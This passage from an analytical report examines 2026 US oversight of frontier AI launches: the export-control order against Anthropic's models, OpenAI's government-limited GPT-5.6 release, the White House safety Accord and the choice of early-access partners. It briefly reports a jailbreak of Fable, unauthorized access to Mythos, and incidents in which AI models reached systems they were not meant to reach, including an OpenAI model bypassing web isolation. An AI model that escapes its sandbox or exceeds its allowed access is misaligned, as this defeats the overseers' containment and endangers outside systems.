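But Hegseth did not issue the order, and other officials had spent the spring repairing relations with the company. Bessent, who received Jassy's warning, had worked with the White House chief of staff to bring Anthropic back into discussions. Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Such denials are easy to make. The stronger evidence is that the administration let Anthropic return to the market while that dispute continued, shortly after the company had filed to sell shares to the public. Anyone trying to destroy Anthropic would have had good reason to keep its best product offline longer.

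The quarrel probably mattered in a less deliberate way, by leaving Anthropic with little goodwill. The company got 90 minutes to fix the flaw, while another developer might have got a weekend. "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor," one official told Axios, and said the people who had argued for giving it another chance now felt betrayed.

There is no way to check whether the administration singled out Anthropic or the most capable model, because it did not think any other developer had a model above Mythos's level. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and on what a company must do to remove it.

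On balance, fear of Mythos's abilities and users best explains why officials wanted the models withdrawn, and Anthropic's refusal best explains why they turned to an order that Friday. This assessment could change if we knew what the government's own tests had found before the letter went out, or whether Anthropic offered a repair that afternoon. Four members of Congress from both parties asked about both in a letter of 18 June, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

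Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said CAISI does such assessments. He also confirmed that no other department had to approve the letter, according to S&P Global (2026). If the evaluation concerned Amazon's jailbreak, officials had about a day to complete it.

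### The lesson for other developers

Other developers could see that a company had refused a government request and received a binding order the same day. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios the next morning. Kessler made the point officially in July, so developers no longer had to infer from Anthropic's experience that a backstop power existed. S&P Global reported that, when asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies were now aware of his bureau's "tools" for restricting the spread of a model whose developer bypassed the executive order's procedure.

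The consequences of refusing are harder to judge. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion, survived nearly three weeks without its best models while still selling its older ones, but a smaller company might not have. One Anthropic customer, the legal technology firm Legion, sued the government over losing Fable and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

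The case also differs from most requests that developers were likely to receive. Anthropic refused to recall a product already on sale after a reported flaw, when officials already distrusted the company over Mythos's users. It had not refused a capability review, since the government had helped test Fable before launch. The case therefore doesn't show whether the Commerce Department would send a similar letter to a company that only declined to delay a launch or hand over a list of partners.

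Anthropic had shown officials its model in advance and still had to take it offline three days after launch. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, Nolan reported.

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI had to decide whether to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and it agreed to do so. A source told Axios that OpenAI didn't know what was happening in the talks between Anthropic and the White House. OpenAI knew how quickly officials could respond to a refusal, but not what they would want in return for lifting an order.

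## Why did OpenAI limit its next release, and were later models treated the same way?

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July. It delayed the public launch because the White House asked it to, and because it thought agreeing was the fastest way to a full release. Google later staged two launches over the same number of days, though it is unclear whether officials had asked for that. The critics' case depends on whether there is a pattern, since one delayed launch does not make official consent a regular condition of release.

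### The request

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month by launch day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met with the White House in early June. The company was therefore already cooperating when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline on 12 June. Fear of the same treatment can't be why OpenAI started cooperating, but it may well be why the company agreed when officials asked for more.

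Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch. They wanted the company to begin with a small set of government-approved partners, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

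Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, rather than either of these offices, runs export controls. He had used them against Anthropic twelve days before he spoke to Altman on Wednesday 24 June. Axios's source said that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The Information's account, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, is harsher. It says Lutnick warned OpenAI against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies, even though the company had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited release. In both accounts he expected several agencies to approve the model, a step that Executive Order 14409 does not contain. He may never have mentioned export controls, but the Anthropic order had already shown OpenAI that he might use them.

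Axios's source said officials chose GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability, and added, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber." If the source described the policy accurately, the government already had a rough rule for a class of models, and other developers could guess whether their next model would fall under it.

OpenAI's own tests gave mixed evidence about how dangerous Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with an earlier version of Mythos on a benchmark of hacking skill while producing about a third as much text. But in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack without building a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "Critical" level in its internal safety rules. No official threshold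 was available for comparison, because the NSA's benchmark was not due until August.

### How much of the limit was OpenAI's own choice?

In its announcement, OpenAI first attributes the limited launch to the government's request. It later writes that it chose "a phased release" because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use such a capable model. It would probably have staged the launch to some extent without any request. According to Axios, OpenAI had not expected to need government approval for each customer or to start with only about 20.

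In the meantime, outside experts were still trying to break OpenAI's safeguards. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that this human testing would continue for two more weeks before the full launch. So the request narrowed the first stage of the release, but it may not have added 13 days to the schedule.

OpenAI still objected publicly to the arrangement, writing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and partners abroad. The reference to defenders was pointed, since the executive order provides for trusted partners to give defenders a head start, and a limit of about 20 customers leaves out nearly all of them. OpenAI said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

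### "Shared with the government" or approved by it?

In the same post, OpenAI described its first customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording suggests that OpenAI chose the customers itself and notified the government of its choice.

Altman had described the arrangement differently to his staff the day before, writing in a memo quoted by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The Associated Press likewise reported that OpenAI said only customers approved by the administration would get the model. OpenAI gave Roytburg and Nolan a third version, in which the company shares names and the government gives feedback.

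Altman's memo is probably the best guide to the process, because he wrote it for employees who had to know which customers they could serve. OpenAI wrote its post for customers, investors and officials, and had reasons to make the process sound mild. The procedure might have changed overnight, but that seems unlikely with the launch so close.

The three versions could also describe a single procedure. If OpenAI sent officials a list and they could strike names off it, then the company shared names, received feedback and needed approval. The important question is whether OpenAI could have accepted a customer that officials objected to. None of these reports mentions a rejected customer, and OpenAI had not named the roughly 20 that were accepted.

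If officials did have the final say, the GPT-5.6 release had a feature of a licence that the executive order lacks, because an official decision directly affected the launch. But that decision was about customers. Officials may or may not have made a decision about the model itself eleven days later.

### The disputed green light

On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had done more tests, and OpenAI's technical experts had stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late that night OpenAI announced that it would launch on Thursday. (The Axios story carries the date of 8 July, which is why some accounts put the clearance a day later.)

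A White House official rejected the story's premise, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the testing and meetings were voluntary and noted that the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Reuters could not immediately verify the clearance (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026).

The denial is less convincing because OpenAI itself contradicted it, not just an anonymous source. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from US government leadership. The official was right that no law required permission, but OpenAI acted as if it were waiting for permission and announced a launch date only when it believed it had been given.

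Unlike a licence, though, this permission was expected unless officials found a problem. On 26 June, OpenAI had said that the government supported its plan for a broad launch soon, barring any concerns in the extra testing. A licence applicant has to wait for approval even if nobody objects. Lutnick's insistence on approval from several agencies looks more like licensing, so officials may have disagreed about which kind of process they were running.

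They may also have influenced the product. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others, but he did not say what the changes were. They could have been only adjustments to the launch plan, or they could have been new safeguards, in which case the government's influence extended to the model's design. Altman was fairly content with the experience and said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". He expected the next model's review to go much more smoothly.

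### Why complying was cheap

A simple calculation shows why a company might agree to a request like this even if it thought that punishment for refusing was unlikely. Suppose that waiting costs a developer W days of sales. If it refuses, there is a probability p that the government shuts the model down for S days, and each of those days does h times as much harm as a day of waiting. Refusing then costs, on average, p × h × S. Complying is cheaper when

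p > W ÷ (h × S)

Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms that the GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June and the public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days later. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July.

| Length of shutdown | Harm per day, compared with waiting | Complying is cheaper if the chance of a shutdown is above |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | The same | 68% |
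| 19 days | Three times as much | 23% |
| 30 days | Three times as much | 14% |

A day of forced shutdown probably does more harm than a day of delay. Customers waiting for a new model are still using the old one, while those who lose a model may already have built products on it. A sudden shutdown would also alarm investors, and OpenAI was considering going public. The factor of three is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the actual ratio.

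The table includes its last row because OpenAI could not know how long a shutdown would last. When Altman told staff about the limited release on 24 June, Fable had been offline for 12 days and had no return date. He had a rough idea of how long a limited release would delay the general one, since he hoped the general release would follow a "couple of weeks later".

The calculation rests on some further assumptions:

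- The preview earns nothing. In fact about 20 companies had access, and OpenAI might have staged the launch anyway. If the request really cost it only half of the 13 days, the thresholds in the first two rows fall to 34% and 11%.
- Complying removes the risk of a shutdown. Anthropic had shown officials its models in advance and lost them anyway, so p is better understood as the extra risk that comes from refusing.
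- The request is a one-off. A developer with four major launches a year would lose 52 days by waiting 13 days each time. If a single refusal would end the requests for a year, and a shutdown does three times the harm per day, complying is cheaper only if the chance of a shutdown is above 91%.

The last of these may explain why OpenAI both complied and objected. The company could easily wait once, but not before every launch, and it called its decision a "short-term step".

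This doesn't prove that the government compelled OpenAI. The compulsion test is whether the company could have withstood the consequences of refusing, and it probably could have, since it was one of the richest start-ups in the world and Anthropic had survived a 19-day shutdown. But the calculation shows that the government didn't have to threaten anything unbearable. It asked for something small while holding a power that could do much more damage, so a sensible company would have agreed even at quite modest odds that the government would use that power. A smaller developer with a single product would face the same calculation with far less room for error.

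### Were later models treated the same way?

Critics immediately called the GPT-5.6 arrangement licensing. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with "no consistent rules". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model". These are fair descriptions of June. But by then the government had intervened in two companies' launches within a few weeks, before it had any settled procedure, and OpenAI described the episode as a stopgap. The releases from July onwards are a better test of whether there was a licensing regime.

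The table below starts with GPT-5.6 for comparison. "Unknown" marks a gap in the evidence, and does not mean that officials played no part.

| Model | Government preview | Request to limit or delay | Time from limited to general release | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Yes, for about a month | Yes | 13 days | Yes according to OpenAI; the White House denies it |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
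| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI cancelled the model | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Google took part in the voluntary process | Unknown | 13 days | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | 13 days | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ergo (Amazon, open-weight) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

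Argon is the most informative of the later cases. Google announced it on 30 September, after officials had finished the Framework, and gave it only to trusted cybersecurity defenders. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reports that Google was taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release process and would expand access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers. Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

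This launch was much closer to the procedure in the executive order than the GPT-5.6 release. The first users were defenders, as intended under the order, and Mills does not describe a dispute, a warning from Lutnick or an approval. The White House could cite Argon as a voluntary scheme working properly. A critic could reply that a company doesn't need to be asked once it has learned what officials want. Either explanation would lead to a quiet launch, so this one does little to show which is right.

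Google also staged the release of its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It* (Park, 2026) reports that Google limited the model to selected cybersecurity experts on 28 October, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its general release on 10 November. Park cites a review in the technology publication Ars Technica that described Carbon as only slightly better than Argon. If Google stages even a small upgrade, staged release has become routine at the company, regardless of who wanted it.

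OpenAI and Google each took 13 days to move from a limited release to a general one, and Google did so twice. The executive order does not set this interval, since its 30-day limit concerns the government's access before other trusted partners get the model. The unpublished Framework might set it, but an unwritten understanding that partners get about two weeks of early access would produce the same pattern.

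Ordinary scheduling would also explain the two-week gap between limited and general release. Both of Google's limited releases were on a Wednesday and both general releases on a Tuesday, which suggests a company calendar. Two weeks is also a natural period for collecting feedback from security experts. The coincidence covers only three cases, two of them from the same company, so it is a reason to ask for the Framework's text but not evidence of what is in it.

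Developers also delay models for reasons unrelated to the government. In May, Google's chief executive promised a major release for June that never appeared, and Axios reported in July that poor morale was part of the reason. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, the most drastic outcome in the table, came after OpenAI found security issues in the model, according to Mills. Counting every late or missing model as evidence of licensing would greatly overstate the government's role.

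Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder for officials to control. A developer can show one to the government or give it to partners before publishing it, but can't recall the copies afterward, so the government can influence only what happens before release. The Framework reportedly excludes open models. If Amazon released Ergo without any review, that would be a large exception to any licensing regime, but it would be consistent with the Framework's reported terms, so it would be little evidence of whether closed models need consent.

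From July to December, then, government review and a partners-first stage continued after the June emergency and spread to Google, which had not been part of it. But GPT-5.6 is the only model for which there is good evidence that the developer waited for official consent. To show that consent had become a regular condition of release, critics would need another case in which officials asked for more time and the developer agreed, or one in which a developer launched over their objections and faced consequences.

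### The Accord

On 29 September, the day before Google announced Argon, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. The agreement followed a series of incidents in which AI models had got into computer systems they were not supposed to reach, including four reported by Anthropic.

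The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
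2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports of the internal team and the auditors.

This resembles how large companies check their accounts, with managers keeping the books, internal and external auditors examining them, and a board committee supervising everyone. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that their safeguards sometimes fail. OpenAI had disclosed in August that one of its models bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

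Trump called the agreement "morally binding", meaning it is not legally binding. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The text of the agreement says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The signatories and the administration disagreed about how much the agreement had settled. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credits the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

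The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the White House published that evening:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
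- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The promises are weaker than the dates suggest. The companies must hire auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its word and still release several models in 2027 before anyone had completed an audit. The companies also set their own minimum standards. The White House said only that they "will aim to" hold the board meeting by the end of January, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

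### Does self-policing count against licensing?

There is some evidence that the administration did not want to license frontier AI in general. The summer's incidents gave it an excellent excuse to do so, but Trump accepted a pledge under which no official clears a model, sets a standard or imposes a penalty. An auditor's bad report would go to the company's own board, which could decide to launch anyway. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day of the signing, the vice president also spoke of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

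The range of risks in the Accord strengthens this argument. A government building a licensing regime would hardly leave biological and chemical dangers, which could kill a great many people, to the companies' own committees while licensing only hacking skill.

But the Accord covers how companies supervise themselves, while the licensing dispute is about who decides when a model is released. None of the four layers deals with government review before release, and that review continued after the signing. Google's chief executive signed the Accord on a Tuesday, and the next day Google announced that Argon was going through the government's process. The Accord also didn't remove the Commerce Department's power to issue another letter like the one Anthropic received.

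The December meeting complicates the White House's side of the argument a little further. Companies agreed their deadlines with a task force under the head of national intelligence, and the White House announced them, which is unusual for companies that are policing themselves. This is still far from a licence, because missing a date doesn't affect a launch. But it gives officials a list of promises to check, and Lutnick had already shown in his letter to Anthropic how a company's commitments can become conditions.

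The Accord is therefore good evidence that the administration does not want a general licence for AI, but weak evidence about whether it wants one for the narrower group of models whose cyber capabilities worry it. Amazon and Microsoft, which develop AI models but are not among the six signatories, could provide a better test. If they can launch their strongest models without signing the Accord and without trouble from officials, the pledge is as voluntary as Trump says it is.

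## Who gets early access, and who chooses them?

None of the Accord's four layers concerns which customers get a new model first. The power to choose those customers differs from the power to delay a launch because it hurts different organisations. A delay keeps the model from every customer, so it mostly hurts the developer and gives no customer an advantage over its competitors. When somebody picks the first customers, the developer can start selling, but the organisations left off the list have to compete, or defend themselves against hackers, without a tool that others have.

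Partner selection is linked to priority access, because an agency that wants ample access to a model for itself has a reason to keep the list of partners short.

### Three ways to choose

At least three arrangements can produce a list of trusted partners:

- The developer chooses its partners and informs the government.
- The developer and the government choose together, as Executive Order 14409 proposes.
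- The government approves each name, and the developer serves nobody else.

Who chooses matters when a developer wants to give a customer early access and officials object. The customer gets the model if the developer chooses, but not if the government must approve each customer. If they choose together, the result depends on which side concedes.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose who first got access to Mythos Preview, the earliest Mythos model. On 7 April 2026 it gave the model to 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic mentioned discussing the model's abilities with US officials,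 but did not mention officials having any role in choosing partners.

Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that some federal agencies were also trying to join the programme. The White House budget office was preparing safeguards so that Cabinet departments could use Mythos, according to an email described in a Bloomberg story carried by the Miami Herald. Axios reported on 19 April that the NSA already had the model, even though the agency is part of the Pentagon, which was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

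At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos, an administration official confirmed to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) gives the figure as 120, which is probably the total including the first 50 or so. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without affecting the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing additions with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

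Officials also had a security reason for caution. Lowenkron and Anderson report that a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced the programme.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new partners, twice as many as the White House had opposed adding five weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of collaboration with the government and others. The objection may have slowed the expansion but didn't stop it. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. They included Samsung and NATO, according to a Financial Times story relayed by 9to5Mac (2026).

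By then Anthropic and the government were choosing partners together, but their dispute over the South Korean telecommunications firm suggests they understood the arrangement differently. Anthropic apparently believed it could still add partners on its own, while officials expected to see every name first.

### The annex of approved organisations

The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June gave officials the final say over access, because it lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for organisations named in an annex. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so in practice the annex became its list of permitted customers. According to Axios, Anthropic referred to "the approved set of providers".

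The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Wingrove and Metz count about 200 firms that had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month. The annex was about half as long as Anthropic's own list, but it isn't clear how much the two overlapped. Outsiders did not know which companies were in the annex when Fatimah (2026) wrote *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

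Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that the letter reflects a wider shift by governments, from controlling things such as a model's code or the hardware it runs on to deciding who may use a model and for what purpose. Even if Anthropic's model stayed on servers in the United States, the annex would still determine who benefited from it.

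The annex had legal force for only four days, because the department lifted its controls on 30 June. After that, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve its other Glasswing partners, but it was still negotiating with the government over their access. This is some of the best evidence for de facto licensing in the record. However, it concerns customers rather than the launch of a model, and Anthropic had unusually good reasons to be careful, since the department could bring the controls back.

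### Did officials keep the final say?

A CNBC story of 17 July, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter. One said that future launches through Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, would need explicit government approval of the partners. A source also said that under Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, the White House would decide which companies got new models. An official replied that the White House does not approve AI releases. CNBC's sources were mostly describing later launches, although The Next Web presented the change as already in effect.

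Those launches don't clearly support them. On 3 September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had slowed the release for more safety testing after finding that Astra might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability under OpenAI's internal rules. In October Anthropic moved its Glasswing partners into a larger programme with three tiers of access. Security teams apply to Anthropic to join. Both companies still run their own programmes, but officials might see the lists before anyone gets access.

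The government also seemed to have its own list, or at least many companies thought so. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the "trusted partner" programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", while companies struggled to find out how it worked.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Organisations with early access | Who chose them |
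|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 named partners and more than 40 others | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 200, once the new partners joined | Anthropic, after talks with officials |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100, all American | The Commerce Department |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 | OpenAI, with government approval according to its chief executive |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | "A limited set" | OpenAI's own programme; any official role is unknown |
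| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | An unknown number of cybersecurity defenders | Unknown |

### What a head start is worth

Mythos Preview found flaws that people and ordinary software tools had missed for years. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Early access lets defenders repair such flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them.

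Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. In less than two months, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching them. A 13-day head start, like the one GPT-5.6's first customers had, helps a company that can update its own servers overnight much more than it helps a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff.

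Even so, a short list can protect many people if it includes the right organizations. When a company repairs a widely used program, every customer who installs the update benefits. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to start with software makers and infrastructure operators, and to give the state time to patch its own systems. The administration had similar plans in May, when a draft order would have let the Pentagon secure its systems and warn others before a public launch, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

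But early access can also be commercially valuable. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of Glasswing's first partners, sell security services that include finding flaws, and their competitors outside the programme had to work without the model. A water company on the same list gets protection but no such advantage, because its customers can't usually switch to another supplier. The case for early access is therefore strongest for organisations that gain little from it besides protection.

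Developers may gain too. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that a close relationship with the government can help a developer win contracts and keep rivals out. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. So far this is a worry about the future, and Nolan also reports that open developers could instead catch up faster because they avoid the review.

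### Criteria and favouritism

Officials have not published any criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early and position themselves for selection. That was sensible advice. Without a published standard to meet, companies work on getting to know officials, and large companies with offices in Washington are much better at that than a community bank.

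WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who worried that this discretion could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. There is no public evidence that officials have turned down a partner for political reasons. The South Korean firm is the only partner they are known to have objected to by name, over its suspected ties to China. But most of the names are secret, so favouritism would be very hard to detect. Officials could answer much of this criticism by publishing each list once the model is on general sale, when secrecy no longer protects much.

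Anthropic wasn't very open either, and didn't name most of its first partners. But a company that Anthropic turned down could try OpenAI. If officials approve both developers' lists, a company they reject can't get access from either, so a government list needs published criteria and a right of appeal much more than a private one does.

There is still a case for involving the state in the choice. Intelligence agencies may know that a respectable-looking partner has links to a hostile government, which a developer could easily miss. Officials can also argue for including defenders who aren't attractive customers. Anthropic's first named partners were mostly large technology companies, and it later admitted that power, water and healthcare had been poorly represented. A government that used its influence to add rural hospitals would improve the list, but from what is publicly known, officials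 spent more effort keeping organisations off it.

RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for staged access, including the chance to vet users, and notes that OpenAI staged the release of a much weaker model, GPT-2, in 2019. RUSI's main complaint is about accountability. It asks who decides who gets access, what published criteria they use, and what those who are excluded can do about it. A government could answer all of these questions and still give defenders access first.

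### Foreign users and allies

Foreign organisations lost the most from the annex. Glasswing had partners in more than 15 countries by early June, and Britain's counterpart to the NSA had said in April that it had access through the country's AI Security Institute. All the organisations approved on 26 June were American. On 1 July the European Commission was still hoping for access to Mythos and was using an OpenAI cyber model instead, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that partner countries should help set common standards instead of having them imposed. A month later, Axios reported that it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the Framework.

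Giving foreign companies early access calls for more caution, because each additional partner could leak that access and American officials find it harder to check companies abroad. But excluding foreign defenders also leaves Americans exposed, since many Americans use foreign products, such as Samsung's phones.

The exclusion also makes sense only while attackers can't get an equivalent model elsewhere. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 in general performance, according to CNBC. A foreign electricity company that has to wait until such models are widely available gets no head start on attackers. It may also decide to rely on Chinese models, a risk RUSI thinks the US government should take more seriously.

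### Reviewer, customer and gatekeeper

The government tests frontier models, uses them and influences who else may have them. In April it objected to new Mythos users, apparently in part because it wanted enough computing power for itself. This is a normal concern for a customer. But another large customer, such as a bank, would have had to negotiate and pay for guaranteed capacity, and couldn't have used the authority of the White House to ask Anthropic to turn other buyers away.

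The NSA's position is especially awkward because its job includes both protecting American systems and breaking into foreign ones. Under the executive order it decides which models are covered, and it was using Mythos by April. A flaw that a model finds in widely used software is useful for breaking in until somebody repairs it, so a long government preview could help the agency's spies while leaving everyone who runs that software exposed. There is no evidence that the NSA has delayed a repair for this reason, and Axios could not establish how it was using Mythos. But the order does not require the agency to report the flaws it finds to the software's maker.

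Government departments also had different objections to Anthropic. Axios pointed out that in June the Pentagon was treating the company as too dangerous for government use, while the Commerce Department was treating it as too dangerous for foreign use. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September, two months after the Commerce Department lifted its controls. A developer in that position can't satisfy the whole government and has to work out which office's approval matters most.

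Some of these conflicts would be fairly easy to reduce. The government could buy guaranteed computing capacity under an ordinary contract. If it can show a real defence need, it could instead try to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Either option would get agencies the access they want without giving them a reason to keep hospitals and banks off the list.

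## Which legal powers stand behind a request?

Suppose a developer gets an email asking for another week of testing before a launch. If the sender works at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the developer loses only some goodwill by refusing, because CAISI can't keep a product off the market. If the sender is Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, the developer must consider that he could sign an export control order the same afternoon.

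A backstop power is most effective as a threat when officials can use it quickly, without getting other departments to agree or persuading a judge first. A company launching in two weeks has little reason to worry about a power that requires a year of hearings. But it may still fear a power that courts might eventually reject, if officials could use it to harm the company before the courts rule.

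Five senators concerned about such requests wrote to the administration in August to ask which laws officials rely on when they tell a developer to modify a model or face an export control. Their letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), gave no example, although OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that his company made "many changes" to its GPT-5.6 release while talking to Lutnick and others.

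Officials have four main powers to draw on:

| Power | What officials can do with it | Main limit | Use on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Require a licence before foreigners get a product | Does not cover American users | The June 2026 letter to Anthropic |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first and demand information | Meant for obtaining goods, not for approving launches | Reporting duties under President Biden; a threat against Anthropic in February 2026 |
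| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Requires a declared emergency | No known use on a frontier model |
| Procurement | Stop buying from a company, or set terms | The Constitution and procurement law | A federal ban on Anthropic's products, which a judge blocked |

### How export control works

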